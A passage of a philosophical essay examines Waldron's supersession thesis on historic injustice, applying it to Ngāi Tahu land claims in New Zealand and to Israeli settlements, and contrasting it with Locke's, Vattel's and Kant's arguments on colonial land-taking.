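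This policy protects private owners more completely than Waldron's argument does, because it protects them whether or not they need the land or have any attachment to it. It has the advantage of spreading the cost of the Crown's wrongs over all taxpayers instead of placing it on whoever owns a particular farm. It also draws attention to land that the Crown could return without evicting anyone. Most of the South Island's mountains are uninhabited. The public may be attached to them, but people could still walk there if Ngāi Tahu owned the land and agreed to keep it open. Supersession is therefore a much weaker objection to returning public land than to returning somebody's farm.

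### What the Crown still owes

In his 2022 reply, Waldron exempts compensation from supersession and sets out what may remain due. He distinguishes compensation for the wrongful act from a further sum, like interest, that builds up while that compensation goes unpaid. He also treats the continued withholding of the land as a recurring injustice, with more compensation due each time. Once circumstances have superseded the injustice, it stops recurring, but the amount already due is still owed and can still attract interest.

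These sums can become very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Crown owed a tribe £1,000 for a wrongful purchase in 1860 and another £100 for each year it wrongfully held the land afterward. If circumstances superseded the injustice in 1920, the yearly charges would stop, and the Crown would owe £7,000. If it paid nothing and the debt grew at 3 per cent a year, it would owe about £134,500 by 2020, not counting interest from before 1920.

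With that much money, the tribe might be able to buy back a good deal of land from willing sellers, recovering some of what it lost without anyone being forced to leave. But the size of the debt depends almost entirely on past events and the rate of interest, which fits poorly with Waldron's wider view that justice should mainly concern present people and resources. He could say that the state need not pay so much that its citizens go without what they need. But then changed circumstances would limit compensation as well as restitution, and he would have to explain why they can reduce the payment but never cancel it.

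Harrison, who separates restitution from reparation, adds that reparation must come from the wrongdoer. In his example of the stranded explorers, the raiders still owe their victims something even if a third group drives the raiders out and makes up the victims' losses. The victims can also claim a sincere admission of the wrong, because the raiders treated them as people of lesser worth. This account suits New Zealand well because the Crown that made the purchases still exists and can pay and apologise. A farmer who bought the land in good faith a century later is not the wrongdoer, which is a further reason to direct the claim at the state.

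Harrison's account requires an injury, however, and an injury is hard to establish when the victims died long ago. One usually measures an injury by comparing how people are doing with how they would be doing if the wrong had never happened. But without colonisation, different people would have met and had children, and hardly any of the Māori alive today would have been born. It is therefore hard to say that the purchases made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem. It is also hard to trace a person's present losses to a particular sale in the 1850s, given everything that has happened since.

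Lambrecht takes both problems as reasons to base claims to redress on the wrong instead. While granting for the sake of argument that changed circumstances can alter what justice demands, Lambrecht still defends the possibility of redress. The defence concerns individuals, and Lambrecht does not say how much anyone is owed.

A wrong-based account still has to explain how a purchase in the 1850s wrongs somebody born in 1990. The easiest answer for Ngāi Tahu is to treat the tribe itself as the claimant. Sanderson points out that an indigenous group can remain the same group while its members change, and that it holds much of its property in common for later generations. The Crown wronged Ngāi Tahu in the 1850s and kept wronging the same tribe for as long as it left that wrong unrepaired. This answer depends on the tribe's continuity, which Waldron questions, but a group can change a good deal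 and still be owed redress for an old wrong.

The philosopher A. John Simmons preserves more of the claim to the land itself. He discusses people who divide an island among themselves and later must make room for newcomers. David Lyons had suggested that justice might require the first arrivals to give up private ownership altogether. Simmons thinks they would normally only have to reduce their holdings to no more than a fair share each. On this view, old rights shrink but remain rights to particular things.

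Suppose a tribe of 100 people once owned 1,000 acres. Now 2,000 people live on that land, and 200 of them belong to the tribe. If fair shares are equal, the tribe keeps a claim to 100 acres. On Simmons's view, these must come from the tribe's original land and might include its burial ground. Someone who considered only present needs could offer 100 acres anywhere, or jobs and houses of the same value.

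By this measure, the 35,000 acres that the Crown left to Ngāi Tahu, one acre in a thousand, were far too little. A larger population can justify a smaller holding, but if all land were equally good, this share would be fair only for a tribe that made up about a thousandth of the people there.

Some writers on supersession propose dividing the rights over a single piece of land. Under this partial restitution, present holders would keep only the rights they need for a decent life and for the attachments they have formed, and the original owners would regain the rest. A farming family might keep its house and the use of its fields, while the tribe regained access to a sacred site, a say over any mining and perhaps a share of the rent. This seems fairer than choosing a single owner, because two communities can both have good claims to the same place. But it also requires them to cooperate indefinitely,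 which is a lot to ask after a war or a century of broken promises.

### Whether the injustice is over

Patton doubts that Waldron's argument fits Australia, and says that even where it works, it affects the rights of indigenous peoples less than many assume. Sanderson thinks the main mistake is to treat the injustices as historic. He accepts that circumstances have changed, but says that wrongs against indigenous people continue, and that people must face them as they are now, even if this means hard choices and probably sacrifice.

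Sanderson also rejects Waldron's argument that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice. Nobody can say exactly what a tribe would own today, but some things are fairly certain. Simmons observes that Native American tribes that lost their territory through force and fraud would not otherwise have parted with the land they needed to survive. It is similarly hard to imagine Ngāi Tahu freely selling so much for so little if other buyers could have made an offer.

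Murdock, a philosopher at San Diego State University, argues that settler colonialism is a continuing form of violence, and that Waldron relies on Western ideas of knowledge and time that make it look finished. In her view, the thesis then helps to place indigenous nations themselves in a past that nobody can recover. She directs this criticism especially at Waldron's claim that changed circumstances can supersede sovereignty.

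Waldron replies that continuing colonial injustice bears on whether supersession has happened but does not refute the thesis. His logic is right, but it makes the thesis less useful to opponents of Māori claims. If officials still treat Māori unfairly, or the Crown still breaks its promises, an opponent cannot settle the matter by citing population growth alone. A court or government would have to examine both what has changed since 1840 and what has stayed the same.

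### Who decides which changes count

Christie, an indigenous legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, objects to how writers on supersession choose which changes are relevant. They use European theories of property, such as Locke's theory that people acquire things through their labour, to explain why taking the land was wrong, and then use similar theories to decide whether the wrong still matters. They rarely ask how indigenous peoples understand their connection to land, how such a connection could end, or which changes would affect it. Christie declines to debate supersession on these terms because doing so would mean accepting them.

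His main example is British Columbia, where treaties cover little of the land. For more than a century, Canadian law denied that indigenous peoples had any substantial property rights in it. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* that Aboriginal title, an indigenous people's collective right to exclusive use and occupation of its land, had existed since the Crown asserted sovereignty. On this view, the owners never lost their title but were only kept from using their land. A supporter of supersession could answer that a title may weaken while others occupy the land. Christie points out that both sides would then be arguing within Canadian law, where courts define the title and governments may infringe it if they can justify doing so.

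He also thinks that fears of a great redistribution were exaggerated, since by 2019 Canada had recognised Aboriginal title to only one area. In August 2025 British Columbia's Supreme Court declared that the Cowichan Tribes hold Aboriginal title to an area that includes private land. The Cowichan are not claiming the private plots, but all parties are appealing, as the Canadian Press reported in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026).

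Waldron has conceded to Christie that his account of the connection between people and land is thin and that indigenous understandings should complement it. Adding them could change his conclusions. Sanderson describes a form of stewardship in which people and land owe duties to each other, and insists that a steward driven off the land has as good a claim to its return as a farmer would. If the connection consists partly of duties, long absence need not weaken it, just as a son's duty to care for his mother does not shrink with each year that the authorities prevent him from doing so.

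Christie argues that the thesis suits only people who already share an understanding of justice, and so should never be used between settlers and indigenous peoples. That conclusion goes too far. Somebody has to decide what happens to land where two peoples now live, and if indigenous understandings alone settled the matter, the other inhabitants could also complain that they had no part in choosing the rules. But Christie is right that neither side should choose the relevant changes alone, because each will tend to pick the ones that favor it. For example, a pākehā farmer who says that his family's higher yields have weakened a Māori title would have to accept that a more productive farmer could weaken his own title.

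## Israeli settlements: a taking judged while it is happening

The Crown's purchases of Māori land were well over a century old when Waldron first wrote about them. In the 2004 article he turned to a taking that was still going on, the settlements that Israelis have built since 1967 in the territories Israel occupied that year. He describes this as looking at supersession *ex ante*, before or during the injustice, instead of *ex post*, long after it. Anyone who proposes a new taking is also in the *ex ante* position, so his answers bear directly on whether the thesis could justify one.

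Waldron thought that both sides already had something like supersession in mind. Settlers hoped that their towns would become facts that everybody eventually had to accept, and their opponents wanted to stop the building quickly, before that happened. Both sides may have meant only that world opinion would come to accept the settlements, whereas Waldron asks whether the settlements could become just.

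Waldron assumes for the sake of argument that founding the settlements was unjust, though he thinks this is undeniable. He lists seizures of land under military occupation, legal devices that deprive Palestinians of land they have a claim to, an unfair division of water, roads and police protection, and the restrictions placed on people nearby to guard the settlements. He also cites the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids an occupying power to transfer its own civilians into occupied territory. In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that the settlements violate international law and that Israel must stop building them and evacuate the settlers. Israel rejects this conclusion. Waldron's description of conditions dates from 2003 and is his own, but most of his argument depends only on the assumption that the settlements were unjust when they began.

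### A reward for holding on

Many people object that the supersession thesis creates a moral hazard by rewarding bad conduct, because someone who takes land unjustly may get to keep it if he holds it for long enough. Waldron admits that this worry, which seems remote when the wrong is 150 years old, seems pressing while the houses are still being built.

He answers first that the passage of time alone does not supersede an injustice. Even the legal doctrine of adverse possession, under which a squatter can gain title after a set number of years, usually rests on what happens during those years. People come to rely on the squatter's possession, evidence of the original title disappears, or the owner neglects the land. A settler therefore cannot be sure that waiting will help, because the relevant changes may never happen.

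This weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because settlers can bring about many of the changes themselves by planting orchards, raising children and persuading the government to build a road. In Waldron's third waterhole scenario, circumstances that an injustice produced can count later, so a wrongdoer does not have to wait for an outside change such as a drought.

Waldron also points out that most settlers have no use for the thesis, since they deny that they are doing anything wrong. It is addressed to people who accept that the settlements began unjustly and wonder whether they must remain unjust. He says that supersession is a frightening prospect for the victims but offers some hope of redemption to settlers who know that they are doing wrong. The objection is about these settlers, who are few.

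### Why the future is no excuse

Waldron's most important reply is that the thesis does not change our present duties. If an act would be unjust now, nobody should do it. If someone has started, others should stop him, and if he has finished, they should reverse the result as soon as possible. The possibility that the result will one day stop being unjust is not "even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it in place.

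Suppose a family moves into a house built on a Palestinian farmer's field in 2003, and everyone can foresee that the family's grandchildren would have a strong claim to stay there in 2063. On Waldron's view, that future claim has no bearing on what should happen in 2003, when the farmer should get his field back. An official could not justify refusing by arguing that returning the field would disrupt a situation on its way to becoming just.

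This seems right, because the grandchildren would have a claim in 2063 only if they had grown up on the field and had no other home. If the farmer gets it back in 2003, they will grow up somewhere else and never have that claim, so returning the field deprives them of nothing. A claim that depends on a wrong continuing is therefore not a reason to leave the wrong in place.

The prospect of supersession may make prevention more urgent. Waldron argues that victims who foresee losing their claim will suffer more, and that their despair makes the injustice worse, though he does not think the despair would be a reason to deny supersession once circumstances had changed. Delay also matters because the farmer may lose his field for good if his case takes forty years, whereas the owner of a stolen painting can usually recover it next year as well as this year. A court that took supersession seriously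 would therefore halt the building while it heard the case.

Waldron says this duty falls especially on governments, because a state that protects a settlement helps create the expectations that may later make it wrong to remove the settlers. He accuses successive Israeli governments of neglecting it.

### Should people pretend the thesis is false?

The objector also suggests that, even if the thesis is true, perhaps everyone should reject it publicly so that nobody takes land in the hope of benefiting from it. Waldron refuses because this would deny people in the future what justice then required, merely to influence somebody else's behaviour. He compares it to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes.

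The comparison fits a child born in a settlement much better than the person who founded it. The child did nothing to deserve expulsion, but it is less clear that the founder suffers an injustice if he has to give up a house he built on land he knew was stolen. Waldron accepts that a principle of justice may contain an exception for wrongdoers, provided that someone argues for it and does not merely assume it out of distaste for violence. If long attachment gives people a claim to a place only when they settled there in good faith, a court that removes the founder is applying the principle correctly without having to pretend anything.

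Meyer and Waligore object to the reply. They treat the thesis as part of a public conception of justice, a set of publicly known principles meant to regulate people's behavior. Any plausible conception will probably create some moral hazard, but one can still be better than another because it gives people better incentives. Waldron acknowledges in a footnote that his argument depends on rejecting this way of thinking. He treats the demands of justice as fixed by the situation, not as rules people may adjust to make the whole system work better.

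Meyer and Waligore have the stronger argument where the rules concern land. People use property rules to decide what they can safely build on, buy and leave to their children, and Waldron relies on this when he says that people are entitled to take their lead from the law. It would be odd to choose such rules without considering how people will act once they know them. But incentives cannot decide everything, because no community should let infants die of thirst to discourage other parents from raiding waterholes. Once everyone has enough water to survive, the effect on future raiders is a good reason to prefer one rule to another, for instance when deciding whether the raiders should get a share of the spare water.

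There are also ways to deter land seizures without denying supersession. Waldron holds that those who carry out ethnic cleansing should stand trial, and that compensation for a wrong can remain due after the claim to the land has lapsed. Such debts are easier to establish when the wrong is recent. Meyer notes that many of the Palestinians whom Israeli forces expelled were still alive, and that their children had a claim of their own because nobody had compensated their parents. A company that seized a quarry worth £1 million would gain nothing if it later had to pay the full value with interest. But a debt is unlikely to deter people who want a particular hill for national or religious reasons, because they might gladly pay for it. Punishing the organisers would be more effective, and it would not require evicting the settlers' grandchildren.

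Waldron's reply works best when the victims already exist and hold something. *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people* (Truccone-Borgogno, 2022) describes a case in which the victims do not yet exist. Two groups, representing industrialised and developing countries, must divide 300 units of permissible emissions over three generations. Each generation of each group needs 25 units to live decently and has a fair share of 50. The first industrialised generation uses 100, while the first developing generation and both second generations use 50 each. That leaves 50 units for the two final generations, whose fair shares total 100. Because both need 25, the final developing generation must give up half of its fair share.

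On one view, future people have no rights until they exist. By then only 50 units remain, so the final developing generation never acquires a right to more than 25. Truccone-Borgogno points out that this gives present people a perverse incentive to keep emitting, since doing so can prevent that right from arising. It also makes Waldron's main reply, that nobody should do what is unjust now, harder to apply, because the excessive use removes the right that would have made it unjust. One would have to explain the wrong in another way, for example by the damage to future people's interests. The Palestinian farmer's case does not have this difficulty, because he owned his field before anyone took it.

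### What the replies leave open

All of Waldron's replies concern a taking that is unjust under present circumstances. They show that nobody may excuse such a taking by appealing to future circumstances, but they do not show that taking from a present holder is always unjust, whatever the circumstances at the time.

The waterholes illustrate this gap. Suppose that F knows in a wet year that a drought is coming and forces its way into G's waterhole, saying that G will have to let it in next year anyway. Waldron's reply rules out this early entry, but not entry after the drought has begun, when G must let F drink.

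A defender of the limit reading therefore also needs the premise that no change of circumstances can make it just to take something from its present holder without consent. Waldron doesn't argue for that premise in his replies to the moral hazard objection. His first scenario even counts somewhat against it, since G loses its right to keep F out even though G has wronged no one. A defender could answer that G must open its waterhole but F must wait until it does. That may be correct in many cases, but it needs a separate argument about when people may take what others owe them.

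Truccone-Borgogno's distinction between strong and weak supersession applies to G's case. In *strong supersession*, duties that arose from a past injustice lose their force because circumstances have changed. In *weak supersession*, someone loses a right because circumstances have changed, whether or not anyone ever violated that right. Waldron uses "supersession" only for cases with an earlier injustice, but his premise covers both kinds.

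Weak supersession has three conditions. The holder must lose the right without choosing to and without having forfeited it through wrongdoing, a new right must replace it, and changed circumstances must account for both the loss and the replacement. The second condition is the hardest for a would-be taker to satisfy, because even when the holder's claim has weakened, the taker must also have acquired a right to the thing. In Truccone-Borgogno's examples, that right comes from basic needs that the taker cannot meet while respecting the old right.

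An appeal to a future need can be legitimate. Suppose that F's waterhole will fail in a month and that its infants could not survive the journey to G once the drought has begun. F must leave now, while both groups still have water, and its waterhole will fail whether or not it moves. G could hardly tell F to wait until its children were dying. The settler family's claim in 2063 is different because the family would have it only as a result of taking the field.

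So only circumstances that would exist without the taking can count in its favour beforehand, while Waldron allows circumstances it produced to count afterwards. This asymmetry is a reply to attempts to excuse a single seizure in advance. It is less effective against people who take land in stages. Ten families might set up an outpost on a hilltop, and twenty years later their children might need water from the village below and a road through its orchards. By then the children's needs are present circumstances. Waldron would say that the outpost is still unjust and should go. But if something had superseded that injustice, the demand for water and a road could look like an ordinary claim of need.

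### Stranded people and pioneers

Whether those children need the village's water depends on where else they could live. In both the waterholes example and New Zealand, Waldron's argument relied on large numbers of people having no practical choice but to stay. He thinks nothing like this is true of the settlers. As he describes it, every settlement is within a day's walk of Israel, where the settlers have a right to live, and a government that decided to give up the territories would bring the settlers back, by force if necessary. Israel did something like this in 2005, when it removed all its settlers, roughly 8,000 people, from Gaza. Leaving was a severe loss for many of them, but they could live in Israel.

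The settlers' aims also differ from those of stranded colonists, who have fewer options than they once had and want to make the best of a bad situation by sharing with the people they found there. According to Waldron, many settlers see themselves as pioneers of a conquest or reconquest that may involve driving Palestinians out. They hope Israel will extend its borders to include them, so that they can choose between the Jordan Valley and Tel Aviv just as other Israelis choose between Tel Aviv and Haifa.

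Waldron presents these two differences together, but they matter for different reasons. A group's lack of alternatives gives it a claim to stay, while its willingness to share affects what kind of arrangement it can demand. Stranded people who want the whole waterhole for themselves must still get enough to drink, though they have no right to drive out its owners. Newcomers who would gladly share but have a good waterhole at home may only ask to be let in. As Waldron describes them, the pioneers neither need to stay nor intend to share.

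Some settlers would reply that they are reclaiming land that once belonged to Jews. Waldron mentions an outpost on the site of a kibbutz, a communal farm, that Arab troops overran in the war of 1948–49. This is a claim for restitution, so supersession can defeat it like any other. A settler cannot consistently argue that Jewish title has survived for two thousand years while Palestinian title lapses in two generations. If the claim rests on what happened in 1948, Palestinians who lost homes in that war can make the same claim.

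The settlements might still become just, despite the contrast with stranded people. Waldron accepts, as a distressing implication of his view, that even ethnic cleansing might produce a situation that people would later have to accept as a matter of justice. This could happen if the people expelled had no real prospect of returning, because the population would then have changed. He still holds that others should block the expulsion and punish those responsible. But the state that expelled people often decides whether they can return. If they cannot return only because that state keeps the border closed, it is still wronging them and cannot treat its own refusal as a changed circumstance.

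### Staying and keeping others out

Waldron contrasts the settlements with Israel itself. He argues that, whatever one thinks of the state's founding in 1948, its Jewish inhabitants now have nowhere else to go, and driving them out would be catastrophically unjust. He concludes that their presence either was never unjust or stopped being unjust long ago.

This does not settle whether Palestinian refugees may return, because both groups might be able to live there. To show that changed circumstances had superseded the refugees' right, one would have to explain why excluding them is now just. Waldron sets aside their claims to property and considers the objection that as many as a million returning refugees would endanger Israel's character as a Jewish state. He does not decide whether this is a strong enough reason to exclude them. He notes that philosophers dispute whether each people is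 entitled to a state, and that most modern societies must accommodate several peoples. But he also says that if any people has a right to a secure homeland, the Jewish people does, given the Holocaust and the long history of murderous antisemitism.

Meyer is less hesitant. He argues that Israel, unlike the thirsty group at the waterhole, cannot plausibly claim an extreme need for exclusive sovereign control of the land, or that such a need arose from circumstances beyond its control. This is a convincing objection to an argument from need, but it does not rule out supersession on other grounds, such as fading attachment, which Waldron also raises. Meyer, however, thinks that the refugees' lost homeland remains central to their identity.

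Meyer accepts that many refugees might have good reasons not to return and might, for example, settle for compensation and control of the West Bank. But he regards this as a decision about how to exercise their right, or whether to waive it, not as evidence that the right has lapsed. The difference would matter in negotiations, since people who give up a right can ask for something in return.

### When force settles the rules

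Waldron's last variant comes from David Hume, who thought that property begins as a convention. People seize what they can until a stable pattern emerges, and then find it worthwhile to leave each other's possessions alone. Before they reach this convention, nothing is just or unjust. On this view, settlers who seize land are helping to determine the pattern that people will later accept.

In that form the variant falls slightly outside the supersession thesis because it has no initial injustice to supersede, so Waldron adds one. He supposes that a convention about who owned what had become established in the territories between 1949 and 1966. Israel's victory in 1967 destroyed the balance of power behind that convention, leaving it weak and uncertain. Settlers who then take land act unjustly by the old convention and by what remains of it under occupation. But if a new convention eventually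 emerges, it will probably recognise some of their holdings, because by then the settlers will possess the land.

In the Humean version, the rules of property themselves change, not just the circumstances, although the reasons for having such rules stay roughly the same. In the waterhole case, a single principle about distributing water to thirsty people first condemns F's presence and later permits it. The Humean version is a plausible account of the way many borders came to be accepted, but a poor guide to whether they should have been, because a convention that reflects a balance of power will tend to give least to those who were too weak to resist.

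Waldron denies that the argument legitimises what the settlers are doing now. Palestinian militants who attack the settlements are also trying to influence the eventual balance of forces, so settlers cannot object to the attacks on Humean grounds, although the attacks may be wrong for other reasons. The argument is a prediction that possession will count for something if the settlers hold on. It does not give them a right to succeed or oblige the people already on the land to let them.

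## The colonists' argument from better use

Settlers who rely on Hume can predict that others will come to accept their holdings, but they cannot claim a right to those holdings. Many Europeans who colonised North America did claim a right, using the better-use argument that someone who would use a resource more productively may take it from its holder. They argued that the inhabitants only hunted or gathered on land that could feed many more people if farmed, so farmers could settle there without permission. The argument openly licensed a new taking from people who had done the colonists no wrong.

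John Locke supplied the argument's main premise in the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought the earth originally belonged to everyone in common and people made parts of it their own by working on them. Land that nobody worked was waste, and remained open to anyone who would use it. On this theory a hunter owns the deer he kills, but apparently not the forest. Locke doubted that a thousand acres of uncultivated America gave their inhabitants as much as ten equally fertile acres gave people in Devon, and he thought parts of America lay waste because the inhabitants had more land than they could use. Others could take even fenced land if its owner let the grass on it rot. Christie traces one of the accounts of property that Waldron touches on to the same book. Locke's theory can explain why it was wrong to take a Māori garden, but it also helped colonists justify taking forests.

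### Vattel's two premises

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), turned this into a rule about nations. He held that a nation may lawfully settle part of a vast country whose only inhabitants are wandering tribes too few to occupy all of it. He argued that the earth belongs to mankind in general and exists to feed it. Nations could divide it up because a growing population had to live by farming, and farmers need secure fields. He therefore held that a people cannot keep for itself more land than it needs or can settle and cultivate. Vattel estimated that the globe could not have fed a tenth of its inhabitants if every nation had lived by hunting, fishing and wild fruits. In his view, Europeans, "too closely pent up at home", could lawfully settle land that the inhabitants did not particularly need or constantly use, and could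 confine those inhabitants to a smaller area.

This argument combines two premises. The need premise is that people who are short of land may settle on land that others can spare. The cultivation premise is that a people has no full title to land it does not farm. The two premises can lead to opposite conclusions. If starving refugees reach a country of careful farmers who have plenty of land to spare, they have a claim under the need premise but not under the cultivation premise. If a rich company with idle fields at home arrives among hunters, only the cultivation premise supports its claim.

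The need premise is close to the duty to share that Waldron derives from his waterhole example, and it applies to every landholder. By that premise, a family crowded into a London tenement had at least as good a claim to a nobleman's deer park as to a forest in Massachusetts.

Vattel's claim that the inhabitants could spare the land also depends on the cultivation premise. Suppose that 1,000 people need 1,000 square miles to live by hunting, and that farming would support ten times as many people on the same area, roughly Vattel's ratio. If the hunters farmed, they would need only 100 square miles, and 9,000 colonists could live on the other 900. Vattel can say that the hunters do not need those 900 square miles only if he assumes that they ought to farm. He does assume this, since he refers back to an obligation to cultivate the earth that he set out earlier in the book.

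The extent of this obligation is also unclear. Vattel requires a people to cultivate its land, but not as well as possible, so a farmer with poor yields may keep his land even if a neighbour could get better ones. His rule therefore threatens property less than a rule that land must always go to its best user. But Vattel's reason for the obligation is that farming feeds more people, and this reason applies to better farming too. If new methods would triple a field's yield, a farmer who refuses them keeps food from others much as the hunter supposedly did. Vattel would have to let a better farmer take the field or explain why feeding more people justifies taking land only from those who do not farm.

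American law took up the doctrine. James Kent's *Commentaries on American Law*, a legal treatise of the 1820s, restated the claim that hunters who hold more land than they can cultivate may not complain if farmers want part of it. It condemned the conquest of Mexico and Peru as an atrocious injustice but considered the French and English colonies in North America entirely lawful. It based this distinction on a contrast between "half-civilized" empires, which farmed, and tribes that supposedly had not advanced beyond hunting, not on whether the English needed land more than the Spanish did. But many North American peoples did farm. Those of southern New England grew corn, beans and squash, and the early English colonists ate their corn.

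Vattel did set some limits on colonists. They could take only part of the country, and a nation could not acquire even uninhabited land by putting up a monument and sailing away. He gave as little weight to the papal decrees that had divided much of the world between Castile and Portugal. By the same rule, he should have been suspicious of royal charters to enormous areas that no European had seen. He praised the English Puritans in New England for buying land from the Indians although they had a charter from their king, and William Penn for following their example in Pennsylvania. But he praised them for their moderation, which implies that they could lawfully have settled there without paying.

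### Two users or two times

In the supersession thesis, Waldron begins with a wrongful taking and asks whether the resulting possession is still wrongful, so he compares the same holding at two times. Vattel instead begins with land that the colonists have not yet taken, mainly compares two ways of using it, and concludes that they may take it.

The two arguments cannot both apply to the same taking. If Vattel was right about the English colonies, the colonists committed no injustice by settling, so later events had no injustice to supersede. A landowner's lawyer could still argue that nobody stole the land and that, even if somebody did, too much has changed to give it back. But anyone who accepts the second argument because they believe the land was stolen has already rejected the first.

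Both arguments make rights to land depend on circumstances. In Vattel's account, wandering tribes could hold the earth in common while there were few people, but had to settle down once there were many. Population growth reduces what hunters may keep, just as drought reduces what the owners of a waterhole may keep in Waldron's example. But Waldron's newcomers would otherwise die, and the owners need only let them drink. Vattel's colonists do not have to show that anyone would die without the land, and they may keep it permanently. In the example above, the hunters would be left with 100 square miles, enough to feed only 100 of them by hunting, and the other 900 would have to farm, leave or starve.

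### Kant's refusal

Immanuel Kant rejected this reasoning in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), but Kleingeld (2014) argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* that he had defended colonial rule until the early 1790s, partly by appeal to a hierarchy of races. According to notes from his geography lectures, Kant said that India would be happier under a European sovereign. By the mid-1790s he was condemning both colonial conquest and the slave trade.

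In the later work, Kant says that a hunting people may certainly resist a farming people that wants it to use its land differently. As long as the hunters keep within their boundaries, how they live there is up to them. Kant thus directly denies the cultivation premise. If the 1,000 hunters have no obligation to farm, they have no spare land.

Kant denies a right to settle among other peoples, with an exception. As the philosopher Thomason explains, newcomers need no consent if their settlement does not encroach on the inhabitants' land. Hunters and shepherds depend on large open regions, so newcomers who want to settle there need an agreement. In Mary Gregor's translation, Kant writes that "this settlement may not take place by force but only by contract". Vattel had praised such agreements as moderation, but Kant considers them a duty. The contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance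 about giving up land, and Kant rejects fraudulent purchases as well as force.

Defenders of colonisation also claimed that it benefited the world. Kant replied that such supposedly good intentions "cannot wash away the stain of injustice in the means used for them" (quoted in Milioni 2024, *Nomads, Territory, and the Kantian State*). This reply does not refute Vattel by itself, because Vattel denied that the hunters had full title to the land and so could say that the colonists' means were not unjust. Kant's reply depends on his earlier claim that the hunters may decide how to use their land.

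That claim needs some defence, because Kant thought that property claims were only provisional until public institutions confirmed them. Hunters who claim a whole forest limit everybody else without authorisation, but the colonists have no authority to decide how much forest is too much either. Kant holds that one party cannot impose its own judgement of what is right on another, so the obvious way to settle the matter is by agreement. This is a better reason to reject Vattel than the remark about stains, because it assumes only that farmers who want the land are poor judges of how much of it hunters need, not that first possession gives a people permanent title to any amount of land.

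Kant also makes some allowance for need. According to Kleingeld, he thought people may turn away a stranger who asks to enter their territory, unless this would lead to the stranger's death. He can thus accept that desperate people must be let in while denying that skilled farmers may take other people's land. But his exception gives the desperate only a refuge, and it is less clear what happens if they can never leave.

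### Newcomers who have to stay

The American philosopher David Lyons published "The New Indian Claims and Original Rights to Land" in 1977, when several tribes in the eastern United States were claiming land they had lost long before. He granted for the sake of argument that the first inhabitants had owned the land, but argued that their rights would have had to adjust as newcomers arrived and land became scarcer. He concluded that the original titles were a doubtful basis for claims in his own day, and that present injustice was a better one. He acknowledged that his focus on theories of property might obscure the legal nature of the tribes' claims. This seriously limits his argument, because a tribe that sues under a treaty or a statute does not need a theory about the first owners of America.

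If Lyons is right, original owners may have to share as soon as newcomers arrive. Rights that depend on how many people need land can change immediately, not only after a few generations. Suppose that 100 people hold 1,000 acres and a shipwreck leaves 20 strangers among them with no way home. If equal shares are fair, the strangers should get about 167 acres and the hosts should keep 833. This change in the hosts' rights supersedes no injustice, because nobody has stolen anything.

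Suppose instead that the 20 are colonists who came by choice and invite 900 more. Equal shares would leave the original 100 with only 98 acres between them. They would have lost nine-tenths of their land through a series of apparently fair divisions, and the result would look much like conquest. Lyons's argument therefore needs a rule about which newcomers can claim a share. Kant suggests one when he criticises colonists who come close to another people only by their own will, not through nature or chance. That rule would give a share to the shipwrecked strangers but not to the colonists, who had homes elsewhere. The colonists' grandchildren are a harder case, because they did not choose where to be born, and they may have the claims of present occupants discussed in connection with New Zealand.

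Even colonists with nowhere else to go would be entitled to much less than a conqueror takes. They could claim a fair share of the land but not the best part, and they would have no authority to set the boundary alone or impose their laws on their hosts. Their claim would also have to be reciprocal, and colonial governments did not offer land on those terms. If the arrival of the English reduced what the Massachusett people could keep, the arrival of a Massachusett family in Norfolk should have reduced what an English landlord could keep.

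Lyons's argument affects how much the descendants of the first owners could reclaim, because their ancestors might have had to give up some land even if everyone had treated them fairly. But it does not show that the colonists were merely collecting what was due to them. Someone who owes a fifth of her income in tax has not paid it when a neighbour robs her of that amount. The neighbour has no authority to take the money, and she has no say in how it is spent.

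### Better government

Colonists could also claim to be better at governing than the people they found. Kant rejects their using force to bring a people without a state into a civil union, because this would allow any means to a good end. This is surprising because he also holds that individuals who cannot avoid affecting one another may force each other to leave the state of nature and live under common laws.

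Milioni surveys several ways of reconciling these views. One is Anna Stilz's argument that Europeans had no right to decide for themselves which peoples already had lawful government, because no international institution existed to decide it. Milioni objects that, on this view, nomads might still have a duty to replace their institutions with more European ones, and argues that a people can form a civil state without settling down. Kant himself mentions a nomadic people with a head of state. If Milioni is right, colonists who claimed to bring government to such a people may have been destroying the government it already had.

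Waldron's "Supersession and Sovereignty", a lecture he gave in 2006 and published in 2013, is about what should happen long after such a government has lost power. People now expect states to do many things that few if any governments did in 1840, such as paying old-age pensions and providing health care for the whole population. Waldron argues that these new tasks are a reason against returning sovereignty to groups that could not perform them. But he denies that his argument would have justified the original imposition, even if the colonisers' government was already far more capable than the one it replaced.

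Meyer and Waligore ask why a large difference in capability should now prevent the old government's return if a similar difference did not justify ousting it. Waldron could reply that expectations have changed, so a government that was adequate in 1840 would not be adequate today. This explains why the old government might face a new objection now, but it does not fully answer the question, because Waldron also denies that a large gap in 1840 would have justified replacing it.

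The best answer is that people have come to depend on the new government. In 1840 nobody in a Māori village relied on the Crown for a pension. Today, someone on dialysis may die if the authority that pays the hospital disappears and no other takes its place. Similarly, a surgeon must not operate on an unwilling patient just because he is more skilled than her own doctor, but if he does, he must not leave her with the wound open. Dependence can thus explain why a government's greater skill does not justify taking power but is a reason not to give it up suddenly.

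This makes Waldron's two claims consistent. It also keeps the argument from licensing efficient states to annex inefficient ones, because the people of a poor country do not depend on a richer neighbour's hospitals merely because those hospitals are better. But it gives the present state a weaker claim to keep its authority than Waldron needs. Once the surgeon has closed the wound, the patient may go back to her own doctor. Similarly, dependence is a reason to keep services running while authority is transferred, and perhaps to transfer it one task at a time, but not a reason to refuse to return it. In 1999, for example, Canada created Nunavut, a territory with a largely Inuit population and its own government, and continued to fund most of that government's budget.

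A state could also have caused the dependence, for instance by closing a people's courts and schools and then citing the lack of them. If settler colonialism is still going on, as Murdock argues, part of the present gap may have been caused in this way. It also matters who chooses the tasks a government is judged by. Meyer and Waligore point out that if indigenous peoples had no equal part in forming modern expectations of the state, those expectations may be a product of colonial rule. A government may look inadequate because it runs no prisons, though its people may have, and prefer, other ways of dealing with crime.

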